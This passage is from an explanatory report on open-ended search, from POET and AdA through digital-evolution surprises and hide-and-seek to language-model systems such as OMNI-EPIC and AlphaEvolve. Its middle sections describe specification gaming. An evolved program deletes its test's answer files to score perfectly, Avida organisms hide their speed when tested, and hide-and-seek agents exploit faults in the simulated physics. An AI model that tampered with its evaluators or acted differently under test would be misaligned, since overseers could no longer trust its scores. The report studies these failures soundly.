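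Wang and colleagues tested whether the detour through other courses was necessary by training new agents directly on five courses that POET had generated and solved. They ran the same training algorithm five times per course. The best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed. Most of these agents had learned to walk up to a dangerous obstacle and stop. One lowered a foot into a wide gap and balanced there until time ran out. Stopping avoids the 100-point penalty for falling, so it is a local optimum like the dead end in the hard maze.

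Wang and colleagues then tried a stronger alternative, a curriculum, which is a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. It began with flat ground and moved step by step towards the target course. They graded courses by how many of three features were extreme: stump height, gap width and roughness. The curriculum could often solve courses with one extreme feature, but it fell well short on those with two or three.

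These comparisons favour POET because every test course was one it had already solved. Nobody chose a course in advance and checked which method could solve it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular target. The skull experiment on Picbreeder has the same weakness. The curriculum got as much training as POET used on the target course and its ancestors, but that total excludes the training POET used on all the other branches in the same run. The experiments do show that a training algorithm can be capable of producing a skill even when training directly for that skill fails.

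### Small steps, unplanned routes

Most changes in POET are small. A mutation typically raises the limit on stump height by 0.2 units, and a training step adjusts a network slightly. The route to a finished behaviour is still hard to foresee, because transfer copies agents between environments and so combines steps from different branches.

In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle forward on its knees. At iteration 400, the program created a variant of the flat course with small stumps and placed a copy of the kneeling agent on it. The copy kept stumbling, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, the program tried this agent on the original flat course, where it beat the kneeling agent and replaced it. After more practice on flat ground, it walked faster and with less effort.

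An engineer who wanted a better walk on flat ground would have had little reason to add stumps, since flat ground has nothing to step over. Without the transfer, the kneeling agent made no real progress in 3,000 further iterations and scored 309, compared with 349 for the upright walker. Both scores are well above 230, the threshold for solving the course, so a pass/fail test wouldn't have distinguished the two gaits.

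In each of three runs, POET tested outside agents on a course about 19,000 times, and about half of these tests led to a transfer, with an outside agent replacing the course's current one. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off in three further runs, POET solved no courses with all three extreme features.

However, not every replacement was an improvement. Scores vary by chance, so an agent can take over a course because of one lucky trial. In a later paper, *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) say that the high replacement rate suggests many false positives. They introduced a stricter rule: a visitor has to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. The replacement rate fell from about 50% to 22%, and the program produced an equally varied and difficult set of courses with about 80% of the computation. So luck, rather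 than useful skill, probably determined some of the paths that lineages took in the original runs.

A person who checks that every step is small therefore learns little about where the search will end up. They can trace a lineage afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did with the kneeling walker, but they couldn't have worked it out beforehand. Although the gait is unplanned, the task is set in advance. All of POET's agents have the same body, are scored by the same formula, and have to cross the course from left to right.

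### Measuring whether innovation continues

The original POET compared courses by settings such as stump height and gap width, so it could detect only the kinds of difference its designers had listed. *Enhanced POET* replaced the list with a more general test, which counts a course as new if it changes which agents do well.

The program runs all current and archived agents on a course, ranks them by score, and converts the ranks to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose three agents rank A, B, C on a flat course, which gives the numbers (0.5, 0, −0.5). A gently sloping course that produces the same ranking is at distance 0 from the flat one, however different it looks. A course with high stumps might reverse the order, because agent C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. The stump course's numbers would then be (−0.5, 0, 0.5), about 1.41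 away from the flat course, so it would count as a new kind of challenge.

On the old obstacle courses, this method needed about 82% more computation than the hand-made list to produce an equally varied set. But it works with any kind of course, so Wang and colleagues could use a small evolving network to generate the terrain point by point instead of assembling it from standard gaps and stumps.

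They also needed a way to tell whether the search was still inventing anything, since there was no goal to measure progress against. Their measure is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A new course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too hard nor too easy when tested against all the agents that the run has produced so far.
- Some agent eventually solves it.

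The count therefore excludes easy variations on old courses and impossible courses. In the original POET, it levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it slowed slightly after 30,000 but was still climbing when the runs ended at 60,000.

ANNECS measures only whether new challenges keep appearing, not whether behaviour keeps getting more interesting. A course adds one to the count whether it demands a whole new way of moving or a small adjustment. The count also doesn't measure whether the behaviour is welcome, so someone worried about safety could use it to check that the search was still active, but not to find out what it was producing.

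Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with direct training on 15 courses from five runs. They used two training algorithms, each with and without a gradual build-up of the terrain. These methods could solve courses from early in a run but did much worse than POET on those from the middle and end. The earlier result therefore didn't depend on one training algorithm, although the test courses were again ones that POET had already solved.

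### AdA: the same idea on a large scale

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for success. AdA's largest version has 533 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It is much larger than the networks that controlled POET's walkers, which had two hidden layers of 40 units each.

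AdA learns in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. In the first version, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a task combines a game, a physical layout and any other players. The version used for AdA adds rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The program can hide some of these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

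XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The team combined 50,000 layouts with 500,000 games to make a fixed pool of 25 billion. Most of these are too easy or too hard to be useful at any given moment, so the program builds an automatic curriculum, choosing tasks that suit the agent's current ability. The team tested two methods of doing this. The more successful one keeps an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, which is the gap between how well the agent did and how well it could have done. A newly sampled task replaces the archived task with the lowest estimate if its own is higher.

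The tasks in the archive became more complex during training, although neither method aimed at complexity. As the agent mastered simple tasks, its regret on them shrank and harder ones replaced them. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, found a similar pattern with MAESTRO, a program that chooses both the setting and the opponent in two-player games. Its laser-tag arenas gained more walls and its racing tracks more sharp turns.

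AdA's program selects its curriculum from tasks that already exist, whereas POET invents courses by altering earlier ones. AdA also trains only one main agent at a time, so there is no exchange between specialists. The unplanned part is which of the 25 billion tasks the agent meets, and in what order.

Once the agent was trained, the team froze its network and gave it several attempts at unfamiliar tasks, letting it remember earlier attempts. It improved with practice on more than 80% of the test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the humans complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. A version trained for cooperation learned to divide the work between two players, with no reward for doing so except their shared score.

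Human players solved a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA did not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so the curriculum had little chance to select them. Even a long and varied training run can leave gaps that reflect what the designers put into the task pool.

### Why the searches run down

Hughes and colleagues distinguish systems that could stay open-ended forever from those that are open-ended only up to some time limit. They put AdA in the second group, with a limit of about a month, which they attribute to the limited richness of the task space and size of the network.

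DeepMind's experiments fit this explanation. Agents trained on the full 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the larger pool helped a large network more than a small one. Enlarging the network also helped less when the tasks were simple. These experiments measured final scores, not novelty, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

Other systems stop producing novelty for related reasons. A MAP-Elites grid with 15,625 cells can hold at most 15,625 kinds of gait, and once the reachable cells are full, the program can only improve the gaits it has. The original POET had a fixed list of obstacles, each with a maximum size, and it stopped innovating once it had used up the combinations its walkers could learn to cross. In both cases the designer set the limit before the search began, even if nobody knew how soon the search would reach it.

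Enhanced POET is harder to classify because it was still producing new courses when its runs ended. Wang and colleagues attribute its slight slowdown to the courses getting harder and taking longer to learn. Computing time then becomes the practical limit, and each run already took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. They also expect the count of courses to flatten eventually, since a walker with a fixed body can cross only so many kinds of ground. They attribute this limit to the world of obstacle courses and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". That is plausible, but they could test the algorithm only in this limited world.

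Fixing less in advance might keep a search from running down. In the 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues suggest letting the walker's body evolve along with the courses, and perhaps the reward formula too. But a designer can rely on whatever is fixed. Whatever gaits the original POET produced, no gap could be wider than 10 units, and every agent was a two-legged walker that earned points by moving forward. If the body and the reward could change as well, the designer could no longer count on either of them.

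## Unplanned behaviour in digital evolution

A designer can rely on a fixed body, world or reward only if the code that defines it does what the designer thinks it does. People who work in digital evolution, which is evolution run inside a computer, have often found that their code did something else.

Lehman and colleagues sort their 32 stories into four groups: badly specified fitness functions, exploited bugs, solutions that exceeded expectations, and resemblances to biology. The last group describes what evolved, not why it was unexpected. The causes of the surprises were bad goals, flawed simulators or tests, and real inventions, though some cases had more than one cause.

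### Goals that left something out

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing.

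The second score closed the first loophole but could still be exploited. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better, which looked like a breakthrough until Krcah watched them move. Each had a large head on a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Gagné and colleagues used evolutionary search to design systems of lenses. The best design performed twice as well as two earlier designs that had looked close to optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Any optical engineer would have ruled out such a lens, but nobody had thought to include a thickness limit in the requirements.

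### Faults in the simulator or the test

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt rewarded fast, smooth stops that put little stress on the aircraft and pilot. He expected solving the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

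That made him suspicious. He could not find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. When the braking force became too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft, and the software got a perfect score even though it had braked with enormous force.

Schulte, Forrest and Weimer evolved programs whose output was supposed to match target answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read them and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test gave full marks to any program if the files were missing. The deletion raised the scores of all the other programs too, so the scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones. Feldt's software exploited an error in how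 the simulator calculated its score, but this program changed the evaluator itself, which it could do only because it had access to the test files.

### Organisms that passed a test by standing still

Charles Ofria ran into a subtler problem in Avida, where digital organisms that perform certain calculations get to run their code faster and so copy themselves sooner. He wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, separately from gains in copying speed, so he tried to prevent those gains. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

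Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test, but outside it they copied faster than their parents.

He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds still crept up, because organisms now performed the speed-boosting calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could benefit from its extra speed afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage and removing any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

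Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms to animals "playing dead", but an organism can do this without knowing it is being tested. The test removed fast mutants that showed their speed and kept those that, by chance, did not. Because Ofria applied it to every mutant for many generations, the test became part of the selection pressure. Fast mutants would have been much less likely to pass if he had used the test only once, on organisms that had evolved without it.

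### Inventions, wanted and unwanted

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved real robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and rewarded them for reaching a lamp. They wanted to know whether evolution would find a well-known design in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, steering the robot towards the light. Some robots reversed into the light instead, and others reached it by spinning in lopsided circles.

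Watson and Ficici found good reasons for the spinning, although it looked wasteful. The standard design needs a delicate balance between the wheels, while many settings produce a useful spin, so a search is much more likely to find one. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds, was less affected by small differences between robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

A search can also find a way around a restriction that researchers meant to impose. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around. The search found a fast sweeping movement that struck the box at an angle that forced the fingers apart, leaving the box firmly gripped. Lehman and colleagues list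 this among the exploited bugs, but they describe no error in the software, only a mistaken assumption that an arm that could not open its own gripper could not grip.

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is harder to classify. He rewarded configurations of a reconfigurable chip for distinguishing a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations one did so perfectly. It worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on the chip's manufacturing quirks. When he disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because they had been affecting it electromagnetically. The circuit counts as an invention because no human engineer would have designed it, but Thompson had tested it on only one chip in one room, so nothing in the test favoured a circuit that would work elsewhere.

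### Parasites in Tierra

All of these experiments except Ofria's had a stated task, whereas programs in Tierra only had to survive and copy themselves. Ray (1995) started Tierra with a single program that contained only the code for copying itself, and parasites, immunity and cheating evolved without further design.

The parasites arose because Tierra's programs locate their own beginning, end and copying routine by searching memory for short marker patterns. In the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long, changing one bit could turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end. The mutant would then measure itself as 45 instructions long and copy only those. Its offspring had no copying routine, but when one of them searched for the missing marker, it could find a neighbour's and run the neighbour's code.

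According to Ray (1996), these parasites could copy themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy. But they depended on the hosts they were crowding out, so as they spread, hosts became scarce and many parasites failed to find one.

In some runs, hosts then evolved immunity, and parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Later, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups of close relatives, as did cheats that took processor time from those groups. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest program needed 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

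Ray had expected to tinker with Tierra, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened. Lehman and colleagues write that complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Ray had not set a goal, so he could not have misstated one, and the parasites used the marker system as he had built it. They were inventions that harmed the programs around them. Even without a fitness function, organisms that compete for memory and processor time can gain by exploiting each other.

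### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, found a similar arms race using reinforcement learning instead of evolution. They trained neural networks to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Each team had one to three players, who could grab objects or lock them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

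Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers were scored the opposite way. Neither team got points for touching a box or a ramp.

The strategies appeared in this order. The count for the last one comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

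| Strategy | Team | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | both | from the start |
| Building forts out of boxes | hiders | about 25 million |
| Climbing into forts with ramps | seekers | about 100 million |
| Locking ramps at the edge of the arena | hiders | about 110 million |
| Riding on boxes ("box surfing") | seekers | about 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | hiders | about 458 million |

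Baker and colleagues expected the fourth strategy to be the last, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. It lasted for another 270 million games, until seekers began dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp and stepping onto the box. They then rode the box to the hiders' fort and jumped in.

Box surfing worked because the researchers had programmed agents to move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were standing on the ground. If an agent held on to the box beneath it while moving, the box moved too. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across a room this way. Box surfing was a clever use of the programmed rules, but it depended on unrealistic physics, and Baker and colleagues count it among the exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment.

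Other exploits were simpler. Journalist Thor Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* describes agents that removed ramps from the game by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. Packt's news summary, *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents*, adds that seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Both exploits relied on faults in the simulated physics. The summary also mentions that, in rare cases, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it forever when the reward included no penalty for leaving the arena. The researchers closed this gap in the goal with a 10-point penalty.

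In one variant, the hiders had to protect food pellets, and Baker and colleagues hoped that they would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the frozen seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. They did this without breaking any rules or exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. The researchers had frozen the seekers to give the hiders time to build, but had not considered that the hiders could move them.

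How far the arms race went depended on the set-up. With randomly placed walls, all six strategies appeared. Without walls, only four appeared, or two when each team also had just one player. Agents trained with too little data per update never learned to lock the ramps. Someone who tried the game on a small scale, or stopped after 200 million games, would have seen no sign that box surfing was possible.

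### How much the stories prove

Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but a selection of memorable stories can't show this, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. That would help, but the answers would still depend on memory and on what each person counts as a surprise.

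The stories could also understate the problem. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific papers usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out the bugs that came before it. A bigger omission is the exploits that researchers never noticed. Feldt looked for a fault because his results were too good too soon, and Ofria did because a number rose when it should have stayed level. If the overflow had improved Feldt's scores by 5%, he might have attributed the gain to ordinary progress.

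Most of the cases also took place in simulation, and they differ in whether the same behaviour could occur outside it. Software that relies on a number rolling over to zero would fail to stop a real aircraft. A program that deletes the answers to its own test could do the same outside a simulation, because real software can delete files. Thompson's chip and the spinning robots show that unplanned solutions arise in physical hardware too.

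### Exploits with and without pressure for novelty

The cases differ in what kept a candidate in the search, and almost none of them involved a reward for being different.

| Case | What the search favoured | Main cause of the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping creatures | height of a jump | bad goal |
| Thick lens | optical performance | bad goal |
| Aircraft brake | fast stop with little stress | flawed simulator |
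| Deleted files | output matching the target | flawed test |
| Avida organisms | fast copying, but not in the test | flawed test |
| Spinning robots | reaching a light | invention |
| Forced gripper | many different box positions | invention |
| Thompson's circuit | telling two signals apart | invention and a narrow test |
| Tierra's parasites | survival and copying | invention |
| Hide-and-seek | hiding from or seeing opponents | all three |

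Six of the ten cases in the table came from directed search with an explicit objective function. Hide-and-seek also had a fixed reward, though the opponents kept changing, and the organisms in Tierra and Avida competed to copy themselves. These cases are good evidence that any selection rule will favour exploiting a flaw in the set-up if doing so gives an advantage, but not that rewarding novelty makes this more likely. The forced gripper is the only case in the table with direct pressure for variety. The elbow-walking robot, which is not in the table, also came from MAP-Elites. Both solutions met the conditions their researchers had set, but two hand-picked successes can't show that such searches exploit fewer bugs.

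Novelty search could be more or less prone to exploits than search with a fixed objective. Under a fixed objective, an exploit spreads only if it raises the score, but then it can take over the whole population. Novelty search can favour an exploit that achieves nothing useful, if its effect shows up in the behaviour descriptor. The reward for each exploit then falls as similar behaviours fill the archive, so the search might find more kinds of exploit while relying less on any one of them. Ecoffet and colleagues worry about the designer's indirect control but offer no measurements that would settle the question.

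Baker and colleagues ran a comparison in the hide-and-seek world, though for another purpose. They trained some agents with count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in and so works much like novelty search. When the count included only the boxes' positions, the agents moved around and shifted boxes a great deal. When it also included details such as the boxes' rotation and speed, they moved the boxes much less. Baker and colleagues concluded that the method works in a complex world only if somebody picks out the interesting details by hand.

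The comparison measured how far agents and boxes moved, not how often agents exploited the physics. It also started these agents and objects in one quarter of the arena, to leave the agents something to explore, whereas the hide-and-seek games started with objects scattered throughout. A direct test would train both kinds of agent in the same flawed simulator, from the same starting positions and for the same number of games, and count how many of the known flaws each kind used.

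## Language models as generators and judges of new ideas

In the hide-and-seek world, agents rewarded for novelty did well only after a person had chosen which details to count. Language models can automate that choice. They can also replace random mutation, which works badly on computer programs.

### Mutations that leave a program working

A small random change to the numbers in a neural network usually changes its behaviour a little, whereas a random change to code is more likely to stop the program running or make it do something else entirely. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaced random mutation with a language model that suggests the kind of edit a programmer might make.

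The model was trained on code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and attach a short message to each change. It learned to predict each change from the original file and the message. During the search, the evolutionary program supplies a message, such as a request for a small change to one function, and the model generates the edit.

Lehman and colleagues first tested this on a short program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor) and counted how often a single mutation repaired everything. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially as they added bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model could fix all five, and its success rate dropped only when they added the wrong divisor. The test favours a model that imitates human edits, since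 misnamed variables are an ordinary programming mistake, but it shows that the model can make several related changes at once.

The main experiment used Sodarace, a simulation of two-dimensional walkers built from weights and springs. Each candidate was a Python program that described a walker. The search used MAP-Elites, with the language model editing the programs in place of random mutation. It started from one hand-written walker and sorted new walkers by height, width and mass into a grid of 1,728 cells. Each cell kept the program whose walker travelled furthest over flat ground.

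Lehman and colleagues ran this search three times from each of four starting programs, with about a million edits per run. Most of the starting programs led to a nearly full grid. When they trained the model further on the edits that had entered the grid, it produced more code that ran, and the search found better and more varied walkers.

Evolution led the model to write Sodarace programs, which it had never seen in training. It still needed help from the researchers, who made its edits work better by rewriting the walker-building commands to look more like ordinary Python.

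Later systems mostly use general-purpose models. The method in *Language Model Crossover* (2023) puts several parent programs into a prompt and treats what the model writes next as their offspring. It also worked on Sodarace, and generally did better with more parents. But a model that can write code may not be able to improve it. *Satori-SWE* (2025) reports that models conventionally trained on software repairs struggled to refine an existing repair.

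### Asking a model what is interesting

Better mutations don't tell a search which results to pursue. A household robot could spend forever learning to lay out cutlery in slightly different arrangements, each of them new and learnable. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that hand-written formulas for interest keep failing because a search finds trivial ways to score well on them. OMNI asks a language model instead. It chooses what an agent should practise next in four steps:

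1. Test the agent regularly on every task and measure how quickly its success rate is changing. Tasks with faster change get a higher weight.
2. Tell the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and ask which of the others people would find interesting.
3. Multiply the weight of each task that the model calls boring by 0.001.
4. Draw the next task at random according to the weights.

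Suppose an agent is progressing equally fast at making a stone pickaxe and at collecting seven pieces of wood. If the language model labels only the wood task boring, the agent will practise making the pickaxe a thousand times as often as collecting the wood.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. They chose 15 interesting tasks and added 90 boring ones that repeated these with larger numbers. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. They ran each method ten times and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

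| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 14 | 82 | 78% |

OMNI also did almost as well as a version whose judge was given the researchers' exact list of interesting tasks. This is limited evidence that the model can judge what is interesting, because the researchers wrote the list themselves and gave the model examples of the choices they wanted. The model was good at spotting repetition, including tasks that merely combined or renamed others. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether the model could recognise stepping stones, which are harder to judge because they look dull at first and turn out to matter later.

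Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, did away with the fixed list and had language models invent the tasks. Their program repeats this loop:

1. **Propose.** Pick a task at random from the archive and show a language model the tasks most like it, including ones that agents failed to learn. The model describes a new task in words.
2. **Build.** A language model writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
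3. **Judge.** A language model compares the new task with its closest relatives in the archive. The program discards the task if the model finds it uninteresting.
4. **Train.** A simulated robot practises the task, starting from a copy of the agent that solved the most similar earlier one.
5. **Store.** The task joins the archive if the robot passes the test. If it fails, the program revises the task and tries again, and eventually stores it as a failure.

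In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the program proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the program left the box out of later platform tasks. In a longer run of 200 rounds, no agents were trained and every task was assumed to be solvable. The three starting tasks in that run contained no moving objects, but the program introduced levers, buttons and moving obstacles.

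Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, uses language models in a similar way but never retrains them. According to Hughes and colleagues, a model sets Voyager's next task, and repeated prompting improves its attempts. Skills that pass a check go into a library, where later skills can build on them.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The best-known discoveries in this area come from systems that use a language model for variation and leave the judging to an ordinary program. Google DeepMind published FunSearch in *Nature* in January 2024. It evolves programs that express new mathematical results. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and can work on code in any programming language. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its loop:

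1. A person writes instructions and supplies a starting program and an evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
5. The best of the programs that work correctly go into the database.

The database keeps some variety among the programs by using MAP-Elites or by splitting them into separate populations, called islands. The language models stay the same throughout.

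AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices in the obvious way takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows with size, because large matrices can be treated as four-by-four grids of smaller ones. The work for an N-by-N matrix then grows as about N^2.792, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method. Mathematicians already knew of methods with lower exponents, but these are impractical. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 14 and equalled it in 38.

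AlphaEvolve evolved the program that searched for a list of multiplications, rather than the list itself. For example, it added a penalty that pushed the search towards simple coefficients. Someone reading the evaluator would have known what counted as success but had little idea that the program would achieve it this way.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists more practical uses, including data-centre scheduling, simpler circuits for computer chips and more efficient training of language models. It also notes that the method works only where somebody can write an evaluator, and writing one can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards before AlphaEvolve reliably produced valid solutions.

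Others have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), a similar system searches for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several more systems from this year, including EvoX, which applies evolution to the search process itself, and KernelFoundry, which speeds up code for graphics processors.

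*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a system that also trains the model that makes the changes. The model learned by reinforcement learning to draft, improve, debug and combine machine learning programs, and an evolutionary search uses those four operations to look for the highest-scoring program. The developers report that the trained model averaged a medal rate of 60.6% on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine learning competitions, compared with 39.4% for the original model in the same search. Improving the search while keeping the model fixed also helped on a separate benchmark, so the gains don't come from training alone.

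### Which of these systems are open-ended?

AlphaEvolve is a directed search, however inventive its programs are, because it looks for programs that score higher on an evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls a fitness function. After reaching the best possible score, AlphaEvolve would have nothing left to improve, while OMNI-EPIC would propose another task.

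The label "open-ended" can be misleading, because a system described that way may still have a fixed goal. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the label for its system, HADA, which rewrites optimization software for 100 rounds. One of HADA's agents may also rewrite its own instructions. At the end, HADA returns the version with the best average score on a fixed set of problems.

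| System | What it produces | What it keeps | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution through Large Models | walker programs | the furthest-travelling walker in each cell | fixed score, many kinds of solution |
| OMNI-EPIC | tasks and agents | tasks that a model finds interesting | none fixed |
| Voyager | *Minecraft* skills | skills that pass a check | sets its own tasks |
| AlphaEvolve | programs | high-scoring programs | fixed score |
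| Frontis-MA1 | machine learning programs | the highest-scoring program | fixed score |
| HADA | optimization software | the version with the best average score | fixed score |

Most of the practical successes belong to the systems with a fixed score, partly because a score makes success easy to demonstrate. AlphaEvolve's improvement can be stated as 48 multiplications instead of 49, but there is no equivalent number for how worthwhile OMNI-EPIC's bridges are. The successes are therefore good evidence that language models improve evolutionary search, but much weaker evidence that open-ended search is productive.

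The systems without a fixed score also have limits. OMNI-EPIC can create only what its physics simulator can represent, and its tests used a robot with six possible actions. Faldor and colleagues report that OMNI-EPIC was still producing interesting tasks when their runs ended, but those runs were short.

### Does superhuman AI need open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, and that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not. They define superhuman intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of tasks better than any human.

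The argument rests on their formal definition. An observer studies a system's artifacts up to time t and then predicts the artifact that will appear at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the average error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for any t and T, there is a still later time T′ at which ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something less predictable is always on the way.
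- **Learnability:** if the observer studies the artifacts for longer, up to t′ instead of t, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). More history always helps.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has worked out the statistics of the static, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model trained on a fixed dataset. Since the model could learn the patterns in the data, an observer could learn them too, and would eventually find nothing new in the model's output.

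They then argue that collecting more data is unlikely to solve the problem. Discovery depends on guessing, testing the guess and building on the result. People seldom record that process in full, so a system would have to go through it itself. Their example is AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts. The experts could study its games and improve, but later versions would beat them again. AlphaGo could only play Go, however, so it was open-ended but not general.

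The conclusion about fixed datasets applies only to an observer who can model the whole training set, which no person can do. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model trained on a fixed dataset may look open-ended to a human with limited memory. They also accept that developers retrain models on new data, and that a model might combine ideas in its prompt in new ways if something outside it checked the results. The claim about superhuman intelligence is partly true by definition, since a system that outdoes every human at research would have to discover things that surprise them. The main dispute is whether current training methods can produce such a system.

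Hughes and colleagues predicted that larger models trained on passively collected data would soon stop improving enough. They named reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its own attempts as well as from human text, as one of four ways forward. Developers made much of the progress of 2025 and 2026 with reinforcement learning, which fits part of this argument.

But reinforcement learning needn't be open-ended. Frontis-MA1 trained on 5,758 prepared tasks, each with its own fixed evaluator, and also improved on a benchmark outside its training set. Many training methods fall between learning passively from text and inventing new problems forever, and recent progress shows that models can improve a great deal through them. It doesn't show whether these methods can make models superhuman at everything. The levelling-off in AdA suggests that training on a fixed pool of tasks eventually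 stops producing gains, though AdA was a far smaller system in a far simpler world.

Hughes restated the case in a 2025 talk. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), an investor's summary of the talk, cites as support AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. AlphaEvolve is an awkward example because people chose its problems and decided how to score its solutions.

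### A judge that is easily impressed

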